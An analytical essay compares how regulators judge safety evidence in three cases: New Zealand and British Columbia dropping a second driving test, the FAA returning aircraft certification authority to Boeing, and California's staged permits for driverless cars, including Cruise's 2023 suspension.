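New Zealand dropped the test to make licences cheaper and easier to get. Neither government's reason was that new drivers had become safer. The total cost of a full licence in New Zealand will fall from NZ$362.50 to NZ$282.50, according to *Improvements to the Graduated Driver Licensing System*, the paper from the Office of the Minister of Transport on which the Cabinet based its decision. Applicants also had to find a roadworthy car for the test, travel to a testing station and perhaps miss a day's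 work. Three in ten novices move slowly through the system or get stuck in it, and a study for the transport agency, NZTA, attributed this to cost, access and anxiety about tests.

The Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement* estimates that removing the test will mean about 100,000 fewer tests a year. That should free examiners for the first road test. In November 2026, the wait for a practical test at Wiri, in south Auckland, had passed 82 days, according to News Wire's *Driving test waits pass 80 days at some New Zealand centres* (2026), which relayed a report by the broadcaster RNZ. This wait isn't typical, because learners were rushing to take tests before the rules changed, on top of the usual summer demand.

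British Columbia gave similar reasons but put more emphasis on Indigenous, rural and remote communities, where road tests can be hard to reach. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs had asked for easier access to licences and welcomed the reform.

### Whether the second test prevented crashes

Both governments also argued that nobody had shown that the second test improves safety. New Zealand's Ministry of Transport found no published evaluation of the test's effect on later crashes when it prepared the country's public consultation. Fully licensed New Zealanders are 23% less likely to crash than restricted drivers, but the ministry acknowledged that experience or personality could explain the gap. In 2022 it had advised keeping the test, based on a limited analysis of crash data.

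The most relevant evidence comes from New South Wales, which dropped its own second test in 2017. An evaluation there found that a two-year clean record predicted crashes better than the exit test, and that the two together predicted them best. This favours the record if a government can use only one, but it also suggests that the test measures something the record misses. New Zealand will also require only 12 clean months, or six from drivers aged 25 and over, well short of the two years studied.

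The Government of British Columbia (2026) pointed out that three of the four Canadian provinces with the lowest road death rates have no exit test. This is very weak evidence. Only two of the ten provinces, Ontario and British Columbia, still had one, so about three of any four provinces picked at random would have none. British Columbia's public safety minister also said that drivers' accumulated experience predicts their later safety as well as one road test does. Even if that is true, a clean record doesn't establish experience, because a driver can get one without driving much.

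### The College's objections

The Australasian College of Road Safety, an association of road safety professionals, opposed removing New Zealand's second driving test unless the government added other safeguards. Its *ACRS Submission on proposed improvements to New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System* (2025) argued that a driver who obeys the rules is not necessarily safe. Someone could pass the first road test, spend 18 months abroad and get a full licence on returning.

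This objection is hard to answer because neither licensing scheme records how far a novice has driven, whereas the FAA counts engine-hours as well as shutdowns. The final New Zealand rules even shorten the required clean period to 12 months. The government could ask drivers to log their solo hours, as learners will be able to log supervised ones, but nobody would be in the car to confirm them.

The table compares the government's original proposals with the College's requests and the final rules.

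| Safeguard | Government proposal, 2025 | College's request | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean record | Any offence restarts the 18-month restricted period | No restart for every offence | Demerit points add six months to a 12-month period |
| Points that trigger suspension | 50 instead of 100 | Lower limit only with wider reform of penalties | Still 100 |
| Hazard perception | Test it earlier, possibly by computer | Computer test for learners | Part of the first road test |
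| Learner period, under 25 | Six months | 12 months | 12 months, or six with 60 logged hours or an approved course |
| Compulsory supervised practice | None | 80 to 120 hours, perhaps starting at 60 | None |
| Minimum age for a full licence | 17½ | 20 | 17½ |
| Alcohol limit for all novices | Zero | Zero | Zero, after a change in the law |

The minister softened the clean-record rule because some people feared that drivers would stay on a restricted licence for years or give up on a full one. The College shared that concern. NZTA advised that a separate suspension limit for novices would be hard to run, and the minister left that idea to a wider review of penalties.

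The ministry advised against removing the test without a longer learner period. The Cabinet agreed to add six months to the learner period but let learners avoid the extra time through practice or a course. Setting up this option delayed the reform from July 2026 to January 2027. The Cabinet also cut the standard restricted period from 18 months to 12, so a young driver who doesn't use the option will spend six more months under supervision and six fewer driving alone under restrictions.

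The evidence for a longer learner period is mixed. The Cabinet paper cited a review in which 12-month periods reduced fatal crashes by 13 to 17% compared with six-month ones, but the American comparison of state laws found no measurable benefit after adjusting for later licensing. If the benefit comes from licensing drivers later, a learner who logs 60 hours and drives alone at 16½ gains little from the new rule. The logged hours may help, but New Zealand's Director of Land Transport considered the evidence for compulsory hours less conclusive than that for a longer learner period.

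In *ACRS position on changes to New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System*, the Australasian College of Road Safety welcomed the alcohol limit and the earlier testing of hazard perception, but concluded that the new learner and restricted stages fell behind international best practice. The AA, New Zealand's motoring association, had said in *Youth road deaths call for bolder licence changes* that most similar countries manage without a second test but require more practice and training from learners.

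### One clean year

One crash-free year reveals little about a driver. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 safe novices, each with a 5% chance of a crash in a year, and 100 risky ones, each with a 10% chance. After a year, 95 safe drivers and 90 risky ones have had no crash. The chance that a crash-free driver is one of the safe ones has risen from 50% to about 51%. It would take about 41 crash-free years to be 90% sure that a driver is safe.

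A crash is more informative, because two-thirds of the drivers who crash in a given year are risky. But only 15 of the 200 drivers crash, so the authority learns almost nothing about the other 185.

The same rates are easy to tell apart with many drivers. A group of 10,000 safe novices would have about 500 crashes in a year and a group of 10,000 risky ones about 1,000, and chance would seldom move either total by more than 60. So a government can find out whether novices as a group are crashing more under a new rule, but not which of them are risky. Aviation regulators have an easier task because engines of one type, unlike novice drivers, share a design, so the record of the world fleet is good evidence about each engine in it.

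Traffic offences are more useful than crashes because they are more common. About 20% of New Zealand's restricted drivers have demerit points. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 10% of safe drivers and 30% of risky ones get points in a year. A driver without points then has a 56% chance of being safe, and one with points has a 75% chance of being risky. Counting offences is better than counting crashes, though most risky drivers would still finish the year with a clean record.

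An offence goes on the record only if the police catch the driver. If police in a rural district catch half as many offenders, 5% of safe drivers and 15% of risky ones get points, and the odds that a driver with a clean record is safe are only 53–47. A safe driver in the better-policed area would have a 10% chance of getting points, two-thirds the chance of a risky driver in the rural district.

New Zealand's choice of which offences carry demerit points makes this worse. Speed camera fines carry none, so a driver's record depends heavily on where police officers are. The College noted in 2025 that running a red light also carried no demerit points, while some low-risk vehicle and licence offences did.

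A clean-record rule may still improve driving, whether or not it can identify dangerous drivers, because a novice who risks six more months without passengers has a reason to slow down. However, in a submission later released by the Ministry of Transport (2026), the road safety consultancy Safe System Solutions said there was little evidence for good-behaviour periods that send drivers back to an earlier stage. It found better evidence that licence bans reduce speeding and drink-driving.

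### What an examiner can see

An examiner can see mistakes that never reach a driving record. When a driver fails to give way, the mistake usually goes unrecorded because no other car is coming and no police officer is watching, but an examiner would count it. A test also requires every candidate to drive, whereas someone who spent the year abroad could have a clean record however badly they drive.

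Many candidates do make such mistakes. In RNZ's *Driver licence system overhaul unveiled* (2026), Mark Revill-Johnson, who heads an association of driving instructors, said that 40% of people fail New Zealand's full test, mainly on basics such as giving way and stopping at red lights. Safe System Solutions put the failure rate at 23% for young drivers who had learned in New Zealand and 56% for people converting an overseas licence. These rates are consistent with the 40%, because overseas drivers took about 60% of the tests in 2024. Only the 23% is relevant here, since overseas drivers who now take the test will still have to. Nearly a quarter of young restricted drivers therefore did not meet the standard on the day, and under the new rules such drivers can get a full licence without anyone noticing that they fall short.

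After failing the test, these drivers could still drive alone between 5 a.m. and 10 p.m., though they could not carry most passengers, and they could retake it. The test's direct benefit was therefore limited to the trips those restrictions prevented. The ministry acknowledged that the test may also have led people to practise more beforehand.

Test results predict crashes to some extent, as the Ohio study found for the first road test. In Queensland, drivers who failed a hazard perception test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. That is a much smaller difference than in the illustrative example, where risky drivers crashed twice as often as safe ones, so a test does not sort drivers precisely either.

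Hazard perception is particularly hard to test on the road. One study the ministry cited found only one suitable hazard per 90 minutes of driving. If hazards arise at random at that rate, a 30-minute test has about a 28% chance of including at least one, and the 60-minute restricted test about a 49% chance. New Zealand's examiners also ask about milder potential hazards, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, so a candidate will usually have something to describe. The ministry had said a computer test would probably be more effective, because everyone would face the same hazards. It chose the road test because NZTA estimated that a computer test would cost NZ$77, which would have made a full licence more expensive than before.

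A test is also only as reliable as its examiner. NZTA has been investigating allegations of bribery and fraud in driver testing since October 2025, according to News Wire's *NZTA driver testing bribery inquiry becomes Operation Kea* (2026), which again relayed RNZ's reporting. In July 2026, 23 testing officers were suspended or stood down, and about 650 drivers have had to retake their tests. NZTA's monitoring had picked up results outside the expected range. This kind of monitoring works because one examiner conducts many tests, so an unusual pass rate stands out. One novice's clean year provides too little data for a similar check.

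### The effect on deaths and injuries

New Zealand's official assessments describe the safety effects in words, without estimating deaths or injuries. In its first impact statement, the ministry warned that removing the test without other measures might make novices less safe, and it listed the safety benefits of its preferred package as unknown. In the final one, it wrote that removing the test alongside the other measures was "not expected to significantly affect safety". It told the minister it had been unable to model the benefit of a longer learner period. British Columbia's July 2026 announcement contained no forecast of deaths or injuries either. The Rotorua Daily Post reported that New Zealand's original proposals could save 20 young lives a year, but that figure came from the AA.

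New Zealand's Ministry of Transport will review the effects after three years, but it will struggle to detect a moderate change in deaths. In 2024, 74 people died in crashes where a young driver was at fault. At that rate, 222 people would die over three years, and a 10% increase would add about 22. A total of that size commonly varies by 15 through chance alone. Injury crashes are more common, so a change in their number would be easier to detect.

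Even a clear change would be hard to explain, because the government is altering the learner period, the restricted period and the first road test on the same day it removes the second. Safe System Solutions had suggested pilot trials and a staged introduction. If New Zealand had dropped the second test in some regions a year before others, and changed nothing else there, it could have measured the test's effect.

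## Boeing's authority to certify its own finished aircraft

A Boeing employee acting on the FAA's behalf usually makes the final inspection of a finished Boeing airliner and certifies it, whereas a driving examiner does not work for the candidate. The FAA took away Boeing's authority to certify finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and finished 787s in 2022. It began sharing the work with Boeing in September 2025 and returned the authority in full in July 2026.

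### What the certificate covers

Boeing needs an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft before delivering it. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell described this certificate as a finding that the aircraft follows the design in its type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design for every aircraft of that model. A final inspector might therefore catch a missing fastener, but will pass an aircraft built perfectly to a dangerous design.

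Boeing's employees can sign because the company holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of its own staff perform tasks for the FAA. These delegates inspect aircraft, issue certificates and rule on parts that depart from the design. Boeing pays them, but it must give them the time and authority to decide without pressure from the rest of the company. The fullest public account of how this works in Boeing's factories is *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

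### Why the FAA delegates

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that some form of delegation went back to the 1920s. He said that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. For decades the FAA appointed individual employees of a manufacturer as delegates, and they answered directly to the agency. In 2009 it put the ODA programme in place to standardise its oversight and ease its workload. Under ODA, the FAA authorises the company, and the company manages the delegates.

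The other argument for delegation is that someone who has inspected 737s for years may well find more faults than a new government inspector. Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, and a senior FAA official told the Inspector General that newly hired inspectors often have a narrow background.

That person also has more to lose by refusing to sign, because the refusal holds up a delivery. FAA managers thought delegates were most likely to be pressured during the final inspection. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million over Boeing's South Carolina plant, alleging that managers had pressured delegates or interfered with their work, in one case during the inspection of a 787. It also found that the delegates had still made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. This is some evidence that delegates can withstand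 pressure, though it covers only the cases the FAA knew about.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The central fault was in the design, so the crashes are little evidence about Boeing's final inspectors. They are still relevant because the FAA had also relied on Boeing's delegates to approve much of the design.

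The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in error, while federal guidance assumed a response within four. The pilot had called the result catastrophic. Some of the delegates knew of the test and did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, also found signs of such pressure in 2019.

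Congress had meanwhile been pushing the FAA to delegate more. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law about three weeks before the first crash, required the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved manual unless it found a safety or public-interest reason to withhold one. The company therefore did not have to earn each function with a track record, as it usually would in a staged scheme.

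Congress changed course in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As Cantwell explains in her letter, the FAA may not delegate the certification of safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them. This requirement addresses the simulator test fairly directly, but it applies only to design and doesn't change final inspection.

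### How the authority moved

| From | Who certifies each new 737 MAX | Who certifies each new 787 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing's delegates | Boeing's delegates |
| 26 November 2019 | FAA | Boeing's delegates |
| 15 February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing's delegates | Boeing's delegates |

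The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority for different reasons in the two cases. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX while the aircraft was being prepared to return to service after the crashes, although a final inspection would not have caught the fault that caused them. It did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality, which a final inspection is supposed to detect.

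Part of the 787's trouble was in the joints between sections of its fuselage. Boeing's engineers required a filler in any gap above 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper, and some larger gaps had gone unfilled. The Inspector General traced the problem to the start of production. A factory is supposed to perform a "first article inspection" on the first parts it makes, to prove that it can build them to the design. Of seven fuselage sections, only one had a record of a completed inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first attempted the inspection on the 534th section it built. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the missing records. The final inspection of an aircraft is a late stage at which to discover that a supplier never showed it could make a part.

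### The attempt to return it in 2023

In August 2023, after more than 900 final inspections, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue certificates again. The official who drafted the request reported a steady improvement in quality. The Inspector General ran a regression on that official's data for the 737 and found that the average number of issues per inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three more issues per aircraft by the end. For the 787, the auditors counted only three inspections before the request, too few to establish any trend.

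The rising count did not support a claim that the aircraft were improving. It does not prove they were getting worse either, because inspectors who have examined hundreds of 737s may have become better at finding faults. The officials had no threshold to compare the count with. They told the auditors that criteria for returning the authority existed, but could not produce them. Instead they referred to a Boeing approach for demonstrating stable production and eliminating undue pressure.

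They also did not know that colleagues were still investigating claims of pressure on Boeing's delegates. Boeing had reported 34 such allegations. The FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. The supporters of the request did have one good point. They could not tell whether Boeing's remedies for pressure worked until its employees were doing final inspections again, because nobody has a reason to pressure a Boeing employee to sign a certificate while the FAA signs them all.

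Senior officials had not approved the request by 5 January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the bolts meant to hold it in place.

By then the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself for more than four years, so the missing bolts got past the government's final check. The accident shows that production was still poor. It is weaker evidence that FAA staff do the final inspection better than Boeing's, though it is usually cited as a reason to keep that check with the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and oversight as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits (Michigan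 Public, 2025).

### Alternate weeks

On 26 September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that its staff and Boeing would certify some 737 MAXs and 787s in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups over the previous eight months, and gave Boeing back the authority to certify all aircraft of both types.

This is a better experiment than anything the FAA had in 2023. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general rise or fall in quality would affect them about equally. If Boeing's delegates had consistently recorded fewer faults in their weeks, that would have suggested they were inspecting less carefully or were afraid to record what they saw.

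The comparison could detect a difference in minor faults more easily than in serious ones. Suppose Boeing finished 40 MAXs a month, so that each group certified 160 in eight months, and inspectors found an average of ten minor faults per aircraft. If the counts varied only by chance, a difference of more than about 0.7 faults per aircraft would be unusual, so even a 10% drop in diligence would probably show up. But if Boeing's delegates missed a serious fault on one aircraft in a hundred, on average, there would still be a one-in-five chance that they missed none on their 160 aircraft.

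Equal counts also can't reveal problems that both groups miss, such as with bolts behind a panel. To measure how often that happens, the FAA would have to take apart a random sample of certified aircraft, or at least have one group re-inspect the other's work without seeing its results. The FAA's announcements mention neither. Boeing's delegates and managers also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results, which gave them good reason to behave well until the trial ended.

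### Measures without published thresholds

After the 2024 audit, the FAA agreed to set "specific and measurable criteria" for returning the authority, with a target date of 30 September 2025. In April 2025 Cantwell asked the FAA to explain any criteria it had set. The trial of alternate weeks began on 29 September. Neither the announcement of the trial nor the announcement of the full return gave a threshold, a count of faults or the number of aircraft inspected. The FAA may have applied criteria internally, but outsiders cannot check the record against them, as they can check an engine's shutdown rate against a published limit.

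Boeing does track relevant figures. Whitaker (2024), in *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan*, told Congress as head of the FAA that he had directed the company to identify performance indicators, with "specific control limits" that would trigger corrective action. Boeing lists six:

- the share of employees proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
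- parts shortages per day
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
- faults that slip through, per aircraft certified, before delivery

The last is closest to what a final inspection should control. Rework and unfinished jobs are common enough to give a usable rate, as engine shutdowns are. The Alaska aircraft lost its bolts during a repair in the factory, so rework is plausibly linked to danger. But Whitaker gave no values for the limits, and the aviation analyst Hamilton complained that Boeing had announced progress while releasing little data to support it.

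The FAA used the same kind of evidence to relax a limit on production. After the door-plug accident it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, as Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. By the summer of 2026 the limit was 47, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) describes a successful "capstone review" with the FAA before that step. Raising the cap while returning the authority to issue certificates puts more pressure on whoever signs them, because the factory is speeding up. Boeing was still struggling to get from 42 to 47 in November, and said it would not rush.

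### Where the inspectors went

The FAA's main argument for letting Boeing issue the certificates again is that FAA inspectors can do more good earlier in production, watching critical assembly work and checking that mechanics follow the approved design. The door-plug accident supports this argument, because an inspector present when the mechanics closed the plug could have seen that the bolts were missing.

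Whether the exchange improves safety depends on how well the FAA inspects the factory floor, and in 2024 the Inspector General found serious weaknesses in those inspections. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, though its rules required only 54. But even if each audit had covered a different step of final assembly, together they would have covered only about one step in 20, and many took place at suppliers. Inspectors largely chose for themselves what to examine, and seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays. Their database recorded which processes they had examined only when they found a fault. They classified three of 107 inspection and testing violations at the 737 factory as systemic, and classified as isolated a violation that concerned faulty work instructions Boeing used on every aircraft.

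The FAA accepted all 16 of the audit's recommendations, but some of its target dates fall well after July 2026. It planned to have a system that could identify repeated violations by September 2027, and to finish training inspectors on the new systems and guidance by March 2028. It has put more inspectors in the factories since the accident, which helps, but it gave up the final check before it was due to finish fixing the earlier checks.

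A safety order from November 2026 concerns the same weakness. *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing had no documents to confirm required inspections of the sealant in the centre fuel tanks of certain 787s. Whoever signs a certificate has to rely on such records for work that is out of sight. Poor sealant there could let a lightning strike ignite the fuel, so airlines must now inspect 60 American-registered aircraft, at about 34 hours' work each. The order concerns earlier production, and the FAA confirmed that Boeing now performs the inspections on other aircraft, so it is not evidence that Boeing's delegates have done badly since July.

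The Inspector General opened another audit that month to examine how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The FAA promised to cooperate fully, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Did Boeing capture the FAA?

Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee in 2024, accused the FAA of trying to recreate the "permissive policies" that had let Boeing sell flawed aircraft (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

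The strongest evidence for the charge of regulatory capture comes from the years before the crashes. Boeing had lobbied for the 2018 law. The House committee also found that FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, had overruled their own specialists on protecting the MAX's rudder cables and on the 787's lightning protection. These events form a pattern, and there is evidence that Boeing was behind it, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

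The FAA's later record is mixed. The request of August 2023 was premature, because the officials had no threshold and the data weighed against it. Their reliance on Boeing's own approach is also uncomfortable. But their superiors still had not approved the request five months later. The FAA kept the authority to issue MAX certificates for almost six years in all, and it limited Boeing's output of its best-selling aircraft for longer than a captured regulator probably would have. Before returning the authority to Boeing, it ran a trial that could have embarrassed the company.

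Pressure on delegates continued after the FAA took over issuing the certificates. On 12 September 2025, two weeks before announcing the alternate-week arrangement, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft to the FAA for certificates. The proposed fines were the maximum the law allowed, but less than the price of one airliner. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the payment did not become public until September, according to *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

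Boeing responded to the proposed fines by saying it was still working to strengthen its safety culture and accountability, Claims Journal (2025) reported. It also points to a confidential ombudsperson for delegates and to a 2025 survey of more than 900 employees, in which perceptions of interference had improved significantly since 2022. That is encouraging, but 38% of those surveyed did not respond, and people who fear retaliation may have been less likely to do so. The survey also predates the return of the certificates, when the pressure to sign would be greatest.

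FAA head Bryan Bedford told Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, that Boeing was "doing much better". He said the aim had been to make decisions more collaboratively with the company without relaxing the requirements it must meet. The 2026 decision is defensible on the FAA's description of the evidence, and nothing in the public record suggests that Boeing dictated it. But the FAA could answer that suspicion much more convincingly by publishing the fault counts from the alternate weeks and the result that would make it resume issuing the certificates itself.

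## California's staged permits for driverless cars

California lets a company remove the human driver from its cars in stages. The company first tests on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel, then tests without one, and finally opens the cars to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each stage. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing.

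The DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules set a minimum mileage for each move to the next permit stage.

| Stage | Human check | Test miles needed first, cars | Test miles needed first, heavy trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver watches and can take over at once | None on public roads | None on public roads |
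| Testing without a driver | Staff monitor and assist remotely | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment | Staff monitor and assist remotely | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set out the details. Before the first stage, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Before removing the driver, it must have remote staff who can answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. At every stage, it must file a description of its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

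During testing, members of the public may ride, but the company may not charge them. The CPUC decides separately whether the company may charge fares, and under the permit system it set up in 2020, it asks for a plan to protect passengers. The two agencies' approvals can come months apart. The DMV approved a large expansion by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in 2025, and the CPUC approved it on 14 August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The expansion covers the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

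California did not issue permits for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until this year. A truck company must drive 500,000 miles at each stage. At least 100,000 of those must be in California, under the conditions where the trucks will work, and the rest may be in other states. Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes and stay off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, unless those roads are on a direct route between depots or similar sites. They may not be used for household moves or carry oversize loads or bulk liquids. Heavy passenger vehicles remain excluded, apart from small buses that a public body or university runs or helps to run.

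### A minimum mileage without a threshold

California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But the DMV does not say how many crashes or system failures in 50,000 miles would keep a company from advancing to the next permit stage, whereas the FAA sets engine makers a maximum rate of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it may consult outside experts.

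The DMV collects data that could support a threshold. Companies report crashes, hard braking, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. When testing with a safety driver, they also report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure.

That last measure replaced a broader one, under which companies reported every disengagement (every time the automated system was switched off), even when the driver was only being careful. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety and that commenters had asked for the change. The old count was seriously flawed because it made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one with careless drivers. The new count may miss some dangerous events. For example, a car can work exactly as designed and still head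 for a pedestrian, and if the test driver brakes in time, the company may decide that no system failure occurred. However, the company cannot leave out a failure on the grounds that a simulation predicts nobody would have been hurt.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" on another point. An earlier draft required a signal on the outside of the car to tell emergency crews whether it would stay stopped, but the final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin. The DMV did keep the limits on trucks on slow local roads, citing homes and school zones, but it widened the exceptions.

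### How many miles would show that deaths are rare

For a fleet with no deaths in *n* miles, the 3/*n* bound comes down to the American human rate, roughly one death per 100 million miles, when

3/*n* = 1/100,000,000, so *n* = 300 million miles.

The required 50,000 miles is one six-thousandth of the 300 million. Driving that far without a death could not rule out a death rate 6,000 times that of human drivers. Together, all companies with testing permits drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that pace, they would need 33 years to reach 300 million.

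Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It could expect 1.5 deaths in 300 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of none. One death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Passing would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

Companies therefore compare injuries and less serious crashes, which are common enough to count. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles on the same streets. A million miles without an injury crash would support the claim that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 300 such crashes, enough for a precise comparison. Even by this measure, 50,000 miles is very little, because an average human driver would have an 86% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

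Injuries are a plausible guide to deaths because many of the same mistakes cause both. But software could avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare, deadly fault that would barely show up in an injury count. The most useful comparisons therefore include serious injuries as well as minor ones.

### Cruise: from the vote to the suspension

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its driverless permits in 2023, two and a half months after the state let it expand. On 10 August that year, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Before the vote, Cruise could give free rides across the city at any hour, but it could charge only in part of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

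San Francisco officials opposed the expansion. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, for example by stopping at an emergency scene. John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, was one of the commissioners in favour. He said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential.

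A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the first driver fled.

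Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet connection problems. The employees had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and did not mention it aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees had known of the dragging before the meetings.

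On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so in effect the DMV sent it back to the first stage. The same day, the CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars, and it later fined the company $112,500 for withholding information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

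Cruise admitted the reporting failure. Whether the August vote was also premature depends on what it was meant to establish. Even if nobody had died, the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven without a driver by the autumn would support an upper bound no lower than 60 deaths per 100 million miles. The commission had no adequate comparison of injuries either, as Reynolds more or less conceded. It moved too early, because it had evidence that driverless cars frequently obstructed fire crews but set no limit on how often this could happen before the service had to shrink.

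But the vote probably did not cause the injury. Cruise's cars could already carry passengers for free on the same streets at the same hour. Having more cars on the road made such an accident more likely, but the software fault already existed. Waymo received the same permission on the same day and kept it. A longer wait might not have exposed the fault, because pedestrians are so rarely trapped under cars that a company could drive millions more miles without it happening. Someone had to think of the situation and test it deliberately, as Boeing had to test the known causes of engine shutdowns before the 777 entered service.

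Reynolds's old job gives some reason to suspect regulatory capture, but a single vote is far from a pattern. The DMV also acted against Cruise twice in ten weeks, which captured agencies don't usually do.

### What can cost a company its permit

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company without shutting it down. It can cut the number of cars, limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a safety driver again. In 2023 the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet, but it now has explicit power to order such a cut.

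The grounds for suspending, revoking or restricting a deployment permit include:

- an unreasonable risk of death or injury
- incorrect or misleading information in an application or any later submission
- failure to answer the DMV's questions properly or on time
- a lapse in insurance or other financial cover
- a breach of the deployment rules

The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice, or 15 for suspending or revoking a testing permit. It can act at once against a deployment permit if the company has misrepresented safety information, has deployed automated functions it did not disclose, or has cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. It can also act at once against either permit for an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

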